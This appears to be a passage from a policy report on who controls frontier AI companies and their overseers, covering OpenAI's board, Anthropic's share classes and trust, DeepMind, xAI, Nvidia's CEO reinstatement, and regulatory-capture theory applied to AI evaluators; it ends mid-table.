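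The government's side of this arrangement has also changed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the White House had recently asked officials at the centre, now renamed, to report informally to a White House office. If Christiano is still there, he works for a body closer to the president than the one he was advising in September. This conflict of interest is worth watching, but no evidence has emerged that anyone has tried to use it.

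Christiano's public views make him an unlikely choice for a company that wanted a quiet director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices.

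His appointment also came weeks before OpenAI's deadline for a second director who serves only the foundation. It clearly meets Delaware's condition, which requires two such directors, including Kolter. California's version refers to a "current" director of the nonprofit. If that means someone who was already on the board in October 2025, one of the directors who sit on both boards should have left the company's board. Because OpenAI added a new director instead, the number who sit on both boards did not change.

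### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years, sued in 2024 to enforce its purpose. He claimed that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. According to Capital Brief, he wanted about $180 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Greg Brockman, and the conversion to a for-profit company reversed.

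The trial in Oakland, California, lasted about three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). To succeed, he had to show that the harm occurred after a cut-off date, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim, according to The American Bazaar. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims.

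According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult.

Musk is right that the verdict left the main question open, though "technicality" is an unfair description of a rule that protects every defendant from stale claims. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose (Fortune, 2026). The verdict also does not establish whether a donor who sues in time may enforce that purpose. The suit was still useful to outsiders, because Kolter's account of the committee's two formal requests came from trial testimony.

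The two attorneys general therefore remain the only outsiders with a clear right to enforce the nonprofit's purpose. Musk's defeat does not bind them, although both have agreed not to object to the restructuring. California's memorandum applies only to the two parties that signed it, so employees and members of the public cannot sue over a breach.

Shareholders have a narrower power. They can sue over the directors' duty to balance competing interests, but only if they hold at least 2% of the company, a stake worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation. If OpenAI listed its shares, the threshold would fall to $2 million, so many more investors could sue. It is less clear whether they could use such a suit to enforce the promise about safety, because on safety the directors are supposed to consider only the mission and so have nothing to balance.

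## Anthropic's trust and founder shares

At OpenAI, nine of the eleven people who can replace the company's directors are directors themselves. Anthropic separates the two roles. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small body of outsiders with no financial stake, chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders control the vote for the other three. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, but buyers get almost no say over either group. A government that wanted control of the company would do better to win over a few trustees and founders than to buy shares.

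### Five classes of shares

Anthropic closed its flotation on 20 November, selling 1.127 billion ordinary shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Zinner reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Anthropic has five classes of shares, according to its preliminary prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

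| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as A |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board, but has no general vote | None |
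| F (one share) | A company that seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Anthropic's largest outside investors hold N shares, which carry no general vote. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, together more than a quarter of the company. However, an N share generally converts to an A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so a sovereign wealth fund that bought Amazon's stake would probably gain voting rights that Amazon didn't have.

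Amazon and Google still have influence through their contracts, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes one such contract, under which the chipmaker Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of cash rent for computing equipment. The interest rate is normally 9%, but rises to 13% for debt issued during what the agreement defines as a breach period. Officials could pressure Anthropic through such a supplier, much as they could have pressured OpenAI through Microsoft.

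The founders' share class is newer than the trust's. Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve it in September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Founder control is fairly common in the industry. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. It is much rarer for founders to hold a majority of the general vote without the right to elect most of the board.

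### Who chooses the seven directors

The general vote fills three seats, and the founders can win all three even if every other shareholder votes against them. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that holders of A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

The trust fills the other four, but Zinner notes that one of these seats needs an additional approval. If that approval has to come from the founders or the sitting directors, the trust can fill only three of the board's seven seats by itself, one short of a majority.

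An empty seat has a similar effect. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, listed the directors in early October 2026, before the flotation. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi held the three seats that the trust did not control. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and, loops inferred by elimination, Chris Liddell, who worked in the White House during Trump's first term. The trust's fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

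The charter in force at the time let the chief executive break ties, so with three directors on each side, Dario Amodei had the deciding vote. The trust had had the right to elect four directors since February, but Narasimhan joined only in April. The trust's directors seem to have outnumbered the others for just a few weeks, between his arrival and Kreps's departure. If the new charter kept the tie-break, every vacancy among the trust's seats still favours the founders.

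Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need a majority of independent directors. OpenAI has promised California that it will keep such a majority.

### When the founders disagree

The F share belongs to a company whose seven members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. Ben Mann, another co-founder, is not a member. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

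The founders' company holds the F share, and a majority of the founders who remain in the company decides how to vote it, so four people are enough while all seven are there. Each founder has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic equity, but they would keep this power after doing so because the F share stays with the company.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that if the founders cannot reach a majority, the F share's votes generally follow the split among the A shares. Ordinary shareholders would then decide the result, though Dario Amodei would have some extra influence because two charities have irrevocably given him the votes attached to their shares.

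The F share disappears if the number of founders remaining, out of seven, stays below three for 90 days. Holders of the A shares would then have the whole general vote and could fill three board seats, while the trust would still fill four. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees are likely to become more important over time.

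### The trustees

The trust has five seats, and four trustees held office when Anthropic went public. The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit.

Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust, is chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October. Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

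When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) said the trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no equity. Holding no equity protects them against financial pressure. If an official threatened to destroy a third of Anthropic's value, the trustees would lose nothing personally. Any fee they receive would matter less than shares would, unless the company could raise it or stop paying it.

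A government could more easily put pressure on the trustees through their other jobs. A think tank that studies defence needs access to defence officials, and a global health charity needs governments to work with it. An official could make either job harder without mentioning Anthropic. These ties don't show that any trustee would give in, and people who have dealt with governments for decades may be better at refusing them. But the trust has only four or five members, and a determined government could learn a lot about each of them.

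### What a government would have to buy, or whom it would have to persuade

A government that bought 10% of the A shares would have 4.99% of the general vote (10% of 49.9%). It could not elect a director, and neither could all the holders of A shares acting together, because the founders have 50.1%.

Buying a tenth of the A shares would also cost around $100 billion at the offer price. The stakes in the prospectus imply that Anthropic has about 12 billion A shares, so a tenth would be about as many as it sold in its flotation.

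The same stake would count for twice as much if the founders were deadlocked, because the F share would then copy the split among the A shares. The government would in effect have 10% of the whole general vote, but it would still need allies to elect anyone. The founders' roughly 1.7 billion A shares would normally outweigh the government's, though in a deadlock the founders would presumably be voting against each other.

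| What the government wants | What it needs |
|---|---|
| 4.99% of the general vote and no director | About $100 billion of A shares |
| The three directors from the general vote | Four of the seven founders |
| The trust's four directors | Three of five trustees, if a simple majority decides, and the additional approval for one seat |
| A say over who the future trustees are | Three of five trustees |

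The third row assumes that trustees elect directors by majority vote. Zinner describes a majority rule for appointing trustees, but that rule may not apply to electing directors. Even a stricter rule for electing directors would offer limited protection, because three friendly trustees could fill the vacant fifth seat with an ally. If renewing a term takes the same vote as appointing someone, they could then let the remaining trustee's term run out and choose a replacement. Within about a year, all five trustees would be on the same side and could meet even a unanimity requirement.

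An appointment requires three trustees' votes whether four or five are in office, since two out of four is not a majority. But the vacancy makes appointments easier to block, because two of the four trustees could do so.

An Act of Congress could get around these arrangements. The bill backed by Bernie Sanders would presumably give the Treasury half of the founders' F votes and half of the trust's T votes. Together with half of the A shares, these would give the Treasury exactly half of the general vote.

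### How the flotation changes the pressure

Anthropic was still a private company when the Pentagon's measures threatened its revenue in February 2026. Its shares are now publicly traded, and a hostile announcement could move their price within minutes. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million A shares. These were worth roughly $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November, so a 10% fall would cost each founder about $2 billion on paper. The charities due to receive most of the money would also have a reason to complain.

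A listing also offers some protection, because US securities rules require listed companies to disclose many of their important contracts. Anthropic would find it harder to hide a major concession to an official, although it could ask to keep sensitive terms private.

Investors can also now sue far more easily over the directors' duty to balance interests. In May 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, meeting the 2% threshold required a stake of about $19 billion. Now that the company is listed, $2 million in shares is enough. An investor who believed the directors had abandoned the mission under government pressure could plausibly afford that, and so could someone acting for a government that wanted to harass the directors.

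### What the trust can block, and who can overrule it

The trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. Anthropic told investors that neither the trust nor its trustees have authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also describes a power to block important decisions.

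The charter examined by loops suggests how both descriptions could be accurate. It required Anthropic to warn the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The warning gave the trust no veto, but trustees who received it in time could ask their directors to vote against the step, or replace directors who refused. The charter also let the trust block anyone from converting its T share into an ordinary share.

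Loops found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and reasoned that any such power must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had said in 2023 that very large majorities of its shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is presumably why Anthropic gives its staff E shares, which carry no financial rights and vote only on a few matters. Rijo adds that employees lose these shares if they join a rival.

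This override would be useful if a government had won over three trustees. The founders could expose what had happened and ask thousands of employees to help undo it, and officials would struggle to lobby that many people quietly. But if the founders decided to accept a government's terms and honest trustees refused, the founders could also ask employees to overrule the trustees. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with a popular chief executive against a board that had explained very little. Trustees whom most of Anthropic's staff have never met might not get much more support.

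### Criticisms of the trust

Critics have long complained that Anthropic's board chose its own supervisors. The board, which included Dario and Daniela Amodei, selected the first trustees in 2023. One of them was Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Defenders usually reply that trustees have filled vacancies themselves since then, and that Shah is the only one of the current four from that first group. This is a fair answer about formal power, but members of a body that picks its own successors tend to choose people they would get along with, and Anthropic's board learns of each appointment in advance.

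Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he did anything wrong as a trustee, but a trustee who might want a job at the company has a financial interest in pleasing its managers, even without owning shares. A waiting period between leaving the trust and joining the company would reduce this problem with few drawbacks.

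Critics also objected to secrecy, and for a long time they were right. Loops pointed out in early October that the trust agreement and a related voting agreement were both private, although the trust helps govern models whose effects reach far beyond the company. The Wall Street Journal's article raised a similar complaint on 22 October. On 26 October, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its prospectus. The filing came rather late, but it answers much of this criticism.

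The terms that remain undisclosed are mostly commercial. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the capacity figures tied to Amazon's, several conversion prices and the price of chips. US rules allow a company to withhold such terms if they are confidential and not material. Without them, outsiders cannot easily tell how close Anthropic is to missing a target, or how much a supplier could hurt it by enforcing the terms strictly.

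Mowshowitz objects instead that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Anthropic told investors that the trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current four trustees cover the last three areas well, but none is best known for work on AI safety. Christiano, who is, left in 2024. Daniela Amodei defended the recent choices on other grounds, citing Bernanke's experience of economic crises and Stubbs's record of following evidence against the prevailing view. Those qualities are good for picking directors but less helpful for judging whether a safety test was adequate. Trustees without AI safety knowledge would have to rely on the company's staff to explain the test.

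The trustees also appear to have no quick way to stop a dangerous release. OpenAI's nonprofit has a committee that can halt a model. At Anthropic, executives and staff decide on deployment under the board's supervision, and the trust has no comparable power. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous and the executives disagreed, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the model might be in use before they finished. A defender of the structure could answer that people who can replace most of a board rarely need a separate veto, because everyone knows they have that power. This argument is more convincing when the trust's seats are full, which they were not last summer.

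Finally, public shareholders have little say over the company's direction, as critics told investors before the IPO. Popular AI acknowledges that the same arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for quicker profits. The complaint also matters less here than the others, because if money could easily swing a shareholder vote, a government with money could swing it too.

### Has the trust ever opposed management?

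There is no public case of the trust blocking or reversing a decision by Anthropic's managers. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, closes with a commentary from the trust, which gives trustees a regular opportunity to criticise the managers. But Anthropic publishes the report, and trustees with a serious objection would probably raise it in private first.

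The lack of public conflict could mean that the trust agrees with management, wins its arguments quietly, or defers to management. The trust has had little time to show which, because it gained the right to elect four directors only in February 2026, and half of the current trustees joined in the second half of the year.

The dispute with the Pentagon was not much of a test of the trustees either, because Anthropic's managers refused the government's demand and the trustees did not need to overrule anyone. The trustees would face a much harder decision if the founders wanted to accept such a demand, a large part of the company's revenue was at stake, and the trustees believed that accepting would betray the mission.

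## Where the board did not decide: DeepMind, xAI and Nvidia

OpenAI and Anthropic have elaborate rules about who chooses their directors, but those rules matter less when someone else makes the important decisions. Google decided how independent DeepMind could be, and Elon Musk controls xAI almost alone. In November 2026, Nvidia's directors brought back a chief executive they had just ruled out, after senior US officials told them it was safe.

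### DeepMind and its owner

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014. The price was $600 million according to *DeepMind and Google*, a history of the relationship, and $400 million according to Sifted. Co-founder Demis Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating terms under which DeepMind would operate as a separate entity. Google also promised an ethics board. Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman pressed hardest for it, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*.

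DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking a firmer arrangement. They proposed a partial spinout and a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups. Alphabet, Google's parent company, called off the talks in late April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

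Alphabet won simply by declining to agree. If it had broken a written promise, the obvious plaintiff was DeepMind itself, but Alphabet owned DeepMind and could dismiss the directors who would have decided whether to sue. The founders might have had their own claim if the promise was in the sale contract, but by then they had been working for Google for seven years.

The promise of independence had some value. Sifted describes DeepMind as operating largely independently until April 2023, when Google announced that it would merge the laboratory with Google Brain, its other main AI group. For nine years Google had good reason to keep DeepMind's researchers happy and leave them alone. Once rivals were investing heavily in AI, it had a stronger reason to put them to work on its own products. An owner can withdraw a promise of independence when keeping it conflicts with the owner's interests, which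 is also when the promise matters most.

A government that wanted to influence DeepMind would therefore do better to approach Alphabet, where Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long together held a majority of the votes. Alphabet also has a huge advertising and cloud business that officials could threaten. An ethics board of Google executives would be unlikely to object to a concession Google had already decided to make.

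### xAI and one shareholder

In 2023 Musk set up xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. By May 2024 the company had dropped that status without announcing it, a few months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. The change probably made little practical difference. A duty to balance several interests matters mainly when directors might disagree with whoever controls the company, and xAI's directors had little chance of overruling Musk.

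In March 2025 xAI merged with X, Musk's social network, and in early 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, bought the combined business. Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each deal. Anyone who wants a say over xAI now has to get it at SpaceX, which filed in May 2026 to sell shares to the public.

SpaceX's Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Before the flotation, Musk owned 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). He would still have had about 84% if SpaceX sold $80 billion of new Class A shares at a valuation of about $1.75 trillion. Wang of Reuters reported that target valuation, and Fortune (2026) relayed a report that SpaceX hoped to raise that amount.

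Musk could also give up most of his stake in SpaceX and stay in control. If one person owns all the ten-vote shares and everyone else has one-vote shares, that person needs just over one-eleventh of the shares (about 9%) for a majority of the votes.

According to the prospectus, Musk can decide "the election of all our directors", and he is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of a nine-member board. The charter also lets him run businesses that compete with SpaceX. Anthropic's founders, by comparison, must agree among themselves and can fill only a minority of the board's seats.

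So a government that wants something from xAI has to persuade or threaten one person, Musk. It has a lot of leverage over him, because SpaceX depends on public contracts and launch licences. In June 2025, during a public quarrel, President Trump threatened to end Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would start retiring the Dragon capsule, which carries NASA's astronauts, but took this back within hours.

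That episode supports the opposite argument too. The government needed the capsule, and Musk could threaten to withdraw it without asking a board or worrying about being fired. A controlling founder can refuse an official demand that nervous directors would accept. But this protects the company only while the founder wants to refuse. Musk had spent the first months of 2025 working for the same president, and if the two had agreed on a change to xAI's models, nobody at the company could have stopped it.

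Musk's position also affects Anthropic, a competitor, which has a contract to buy computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX is therefore another supplier through which officials could put pressure on Anthropic.

### Nvidia loses its chief executive for eleven days

Nvidia is a chip supplier, not an AI developer, but it dominates the market for the chips that developers use to train their models. Anyone who can influence who runs Nvidia could therefore gain influence over who gets those chips. The company has no special trust or golden share, and its directors answer to ordinary shareholders.

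On 8 November 2026 Nvidia opened an investigation, under a committee of independent directors, into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive. The reports concerned an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. The Justice Department was already investigating Megaspeed over possible export control violations. Jensen Huang says he does not believe she is a Chinese asset. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that month that the department had reached no conclusion on whether she was.

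The board at first expressed confidence in Huang. Four days later he resigned as president, chief executive and director. Nvidia named its finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive, made the director Harvey Jones its first board chair, and began searching for a successor.

The administration was divided. On Sunday 15 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for a wholesale cleaning at Nvidia, but the next day Trump backed Huang's return (Condon and Chan, 2026, *Nvidia rejects Jensen Huang's offer to return as CEO*). On 17 November Huang offered to come back. That afternoon Jones told investors that the board had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO".

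*Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal* (Kahl, 2026) reports that the directors had changed their minds by the following Sunday, 22 November. They announced Huang's reinstatement on Monday morning, and Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher, at $165.57. That implies a price of about $124 before the news, 48% below October's record.

### Who said what

Nvidia announced that the vote was unanimous and followed a series of meetings with Huang that had satisfied the directors about his candour and ability to lead. The board said it was also confident, based on "input from senior levels of the United States government", that his return posed no national security risk. The announcement did not name any official or describe what the government had said. Nvidia added that the directors' investigation would continue and that a new board committee would oversee export controls and security.

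Trump claimed much more, telling CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, Associated Press). He would not say whether he had called into the board meeting, but added, "Basically, I was represented at the board." Asked whether the fall in the share price had influenced him, he answered "Probably so", though he said the long term mattered more (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved'*). Trump often exaggerates his part in events, so these statements are better evidence of what he wanted than of why the directors acted as they did.

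Other officials gave accounts that do not quite match. Trump said that Huang had been "exonerated". Vice President JD Vance said on 25 November that officials had told him Huang was not under investigation, in which case there would have been nothing to exonerate him from. Blanche described a "collective consensus" among federal agencies that there was no security risk (Gooding, *DOJ Pressed on Trump’s Claim Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Was ‘Exonerated’*). Asked whether he had assured Trump that Huang would not face an indictment, Blanche nodded. In early December he said that anyone at Nvidia found to have committed a crime, including the chief executive, would face charges (Ma, 2026, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'*).

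The account of what happened in between comes mostly from unnamed sources. The New York Times reported that Trump had asked Vance to talk to Huang and work with the board. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026), over the weekend Vance helped secure two assurances that the directors needed: that the administration did not consider Huang a security threat, and that he was not facing criminal charges.

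Huang confirmed part of this at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December. He testified that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vance had offered to make officials available to give the board assurances about his return. This is some of the strongest evidence of official involvement, because Huang was under oath and had little reason to invent it.

Much of the hearing was about other things. Huang apologised for falling short of the company's standards and said he now believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he maintained that Nvidia had obeyed export controls. He also said he "did not volunteer" his affairs to the board. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, told Huang he did not believe any of it and called for subpoenas of the directors (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). During the hearing, Trump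 posted that the investigation into Nvidia should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be free to carry on if it found nothing important (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026).

### Security vetting or influence?

There is a respectable case that this was ordinary vetting. The directors needed to know whether a foreign intelligence service had compromised their chief executive, and they had no good way to find out themselves, but the government did. Reinstating Huang without asking the government would have been reckless, and Blanche's account suggests that several agencies had a view. Vance's offer of access to officials fits this reading quite well.

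The directors also had strong commercial reasons to want Huang back. Employees, investors and other technology executives were campaigning for him, and the share price had nearly halved in about a month. Fried (2026), defending the board in *Harvard Law professor*, argues that governance should promote shareholder value and that the results justify the board's decision. A 33% rise strongly supports that argument, at least for a board whose main duty is to shareholders.

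But the government can vet candidates without the president campaigning for one of them. Trump had backed Huang's return by 16 November, and on 22 November he posted that it would be best for the company and the country. If a board asks for a security assessment after that, both the board and the officials who write the assessment know which answer the president wants. The directors also relied on the government's answer before finishing their own inquiry into the same question.

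The reported assurance about criminal charges is even harder to explain as vetting. Intelligence agencies assess whether someone like Huang is a security risk, but a company would not normally expect the vice president to settle over a weekend whether prosecutors might charge him, particularly during a criminal investigation of one of its customers. The assurance probably also mattered a great deal to the directors, who could face lawsuits if they ignored a known danger. *Trump’s 'assurance' to Nvidia’s board over national security* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a governance expert who said the reversal became inevitable once the board was no longer "legally vulnerable".

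Government influence therefore seems likely to have affected the decision, and the vetting explains only part of it. It is much less clear that the influence was decisive, because the directors might have reversed themselves a few weeks later anyway, once their inquiry had cleared Huang or the shares had fallen further. No evidence has emerged that anyone threatened them, and the benefit to the share price was reason enough to reverse without a threat.

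Capture would require more than this, because it has to last. The episode does leave the administration with some lasting advantages. Huang knows that the president helped him get his job back, and the assurance about charges still depends on what prosecutors find, as Blanche's December remark made clear. Nvidia also needs export licences from the same government. The board has become a weaker check on Huang, and governance experts quoted in *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang* (Bomey, 2026) expect it to be nearly powerless from now on. If Nvidia began to favour the president's allies when it allocated scarce chips, this would start to look like capture, but there is no sign of such favouritism so far.

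The government would have had just as much power over the appointment if it had wanted Huang gone. Officials could have said they were unable to rule out a security risk and declined to explain because the evidence was classified. The board could not have checked this and would hardly have dared to reinstate him. An AI developer whose chief executive needs a security clearance is exposed in much the same way, because the government can in effect veto the person who runs the company without owning shares or publishing its reasons.

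More details of the bargaining may become public. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the export licences, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. The directors know what the government told them, but they have not yet had to testify.

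## How oversight bodies are captured by companies and by governments

Nvidia's directors relied on the government's word that their chief executive was not a security risk, because they had no good way to check for themselves. Most people likewise have no good way to check whether a new AI model is safe, so they have to trust a regulator, a government institute or a private evaluator. Anyone who can influence that body can use its reputation without needing a vote on the developer's board.

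### Why concentrated interests win

The economist George Stigler (1971) argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries usually acquire their regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million people $2 a year and earns four companies $50 million each. The public loses the same $200 million that the companies gain, but hardly anyone will spend an afternoon fighting over $2, while each company can afford a team of lobbyists. The companies also know about the rule, while most of the public will never hear of it.

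Frontier AI fits this pattern fairly well, since a handful of developers have a great deal at stake in a few technical rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI also threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry, any of which might want a regulator to hold it back for reasons unrelated to safety. Ministers have concentrated interests too. A minister may have a lot to gain from a favourable test result before an election, and the public may never learn that the minister asked for one.

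### What honesty has to be worth

Stigler explained why companies want to influence regulators but said less about what happens inside the agency. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991) modelled this in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*. In their model, a legislature cannot tell how cheaply a company could operate, so it employs an agency to find out. The agency cannot forge evidence, but it can hide what it finds and report that it learned nothing, and the company may reward it for doing so. An AI evaluator could likewise call a worrying result inconclusive, which is much safer for the evaluator than inventing a reassuring one.

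A simplified version of their condition needs three quantities. G is what leniency is worth to the company, k is the share of the company's spending that actually benefits the official, and h is what honesty is worth to the official, including pride, reputation and the risk of punishment for lying. The company cannot profitably buy the official's silence if

h ≥ k × G

In a hypothetical case, leniency is worth 100 to the company, but only 30% of what it spends reaches the official because it has to disguise the payment as, say, a consultancy for a relative. Honesty must then be worth at least 30 to the official to prevent a bribe. If it is worth only 20, the company can spend about 67, deliver just over 20, and still come out about 33 ahead.

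The state can therefore make honesty more rewarding, or make favours harder to deliver by banning gifts and later jobs. Laffont and Tirole stressed a less obvious defence: reducing what the company stands to gain from a lenient report, even if this reduces efficiency. For a model release, that could mean responding to a bad result with a short delay and a fix instead of cancellation. But such mild consequences may not worry the company enough.

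Adding a second evaluator can also make the system safer if both must approve a release, but it can weaken the system if the company may choose which one to ask. For example, if honesty is worth 20 to each of two officials and both must approve, buying both costs about 133, more than the 100 the company would gain. If the company may choose, it needs to buy only the cheaper one.

The condition looks worse when the pressure comes from a government, because threatening an official takes less than bribing one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that dismissing an official would do 5 units of harm to a minister through bad headlines and 50 to the official through lost salary and career. Honesty now has to be worth 50 to the official. If the official gives in, the minister never has to carry out the threat and avoids even the 5 units of harm.

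### Influence without a bribe

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that capture need not involve corruption, and in AI the non-corrupt routes probably matter more. The most obvious is dependence on information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper that is sceptical of hasty AI regulation, argues that policymakers who know they lack expertise get it from big technology companies, which have their own interests. An official who has seen a problem only through a company's data may sincerely come to share the company's view of it.

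Developers can also influence evaluators by controlling access to their models. Evaluators need access to a model to say anything useful about it, so a developer can reward friendly ones with earlier or deeper access. The developer doesn't have to threaten anyone, because evaluators can work out for themselves which findings would make the next agreement harder to negotiate.

The prospect of future jobs can also compromise oversight. Developers pay far more than governments or charities, and people often move between the three. An evaluator's employee who hopes to work at a developer in two years may write slightly gentler reports without noticing. A former trustee now works for Anthropic, and Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board while still advising the US government's testing centre. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR, the nonprofit evaluator she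 founded, has to compete directly with AI companies for staff and is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

A shared outlook is harder to prevent, because a rule against accepting gifts does not address it. Evaluators and developers' safety staff often trained together, read the same papers and worry about the same risks. This helps them communicate, but it can also lead them all to overlook the same assumptions.

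Ministers have simpler methods of capture, such as cutting a testing body's budget, replacing its head, or moving its work to an agency that is easier to direct. These are normal parts of running a government, so an outsider will struggle to tell whether a change is routine or a punishment.

### What would count as proof

A decision that an industry likes is not necessarily a sign of capture. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of capture as the process by which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". That definition is broad enough to include a company correcting a factual error in a draft rule.

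*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a higher standard. Under its definition, regulation is captured when an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs it away from the public interest and towards the industry's. To prove capture, an accuser must state what the public interest required, in terms specific enough to dispute. They must also show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry pursued this shift in a way that could plausibly have worked.

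They also distinguished strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good. Abolishing an agency makes sense only when capture is strong, so a company that wants no oversight has an incentive to describe every flaw as strong capture.

The same tests apply to capture by a government, with officials in place of the industry. They are hard to meet because the evidence of intent is usually in private messages. But opportunity is so common in a small field that almost every AI evaluator would count as captured if opportunity alone were enough. The charge that Dario Amodei's proposed law for frontier developers is regulatory capture has to meet this standard too.

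### What researchers have found in AI policy

In the best-known study of capture in AI, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed only 17 experts on US AI policy and counted the channels of industry influence the experts raised.

| Channel | Interviews that raised it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
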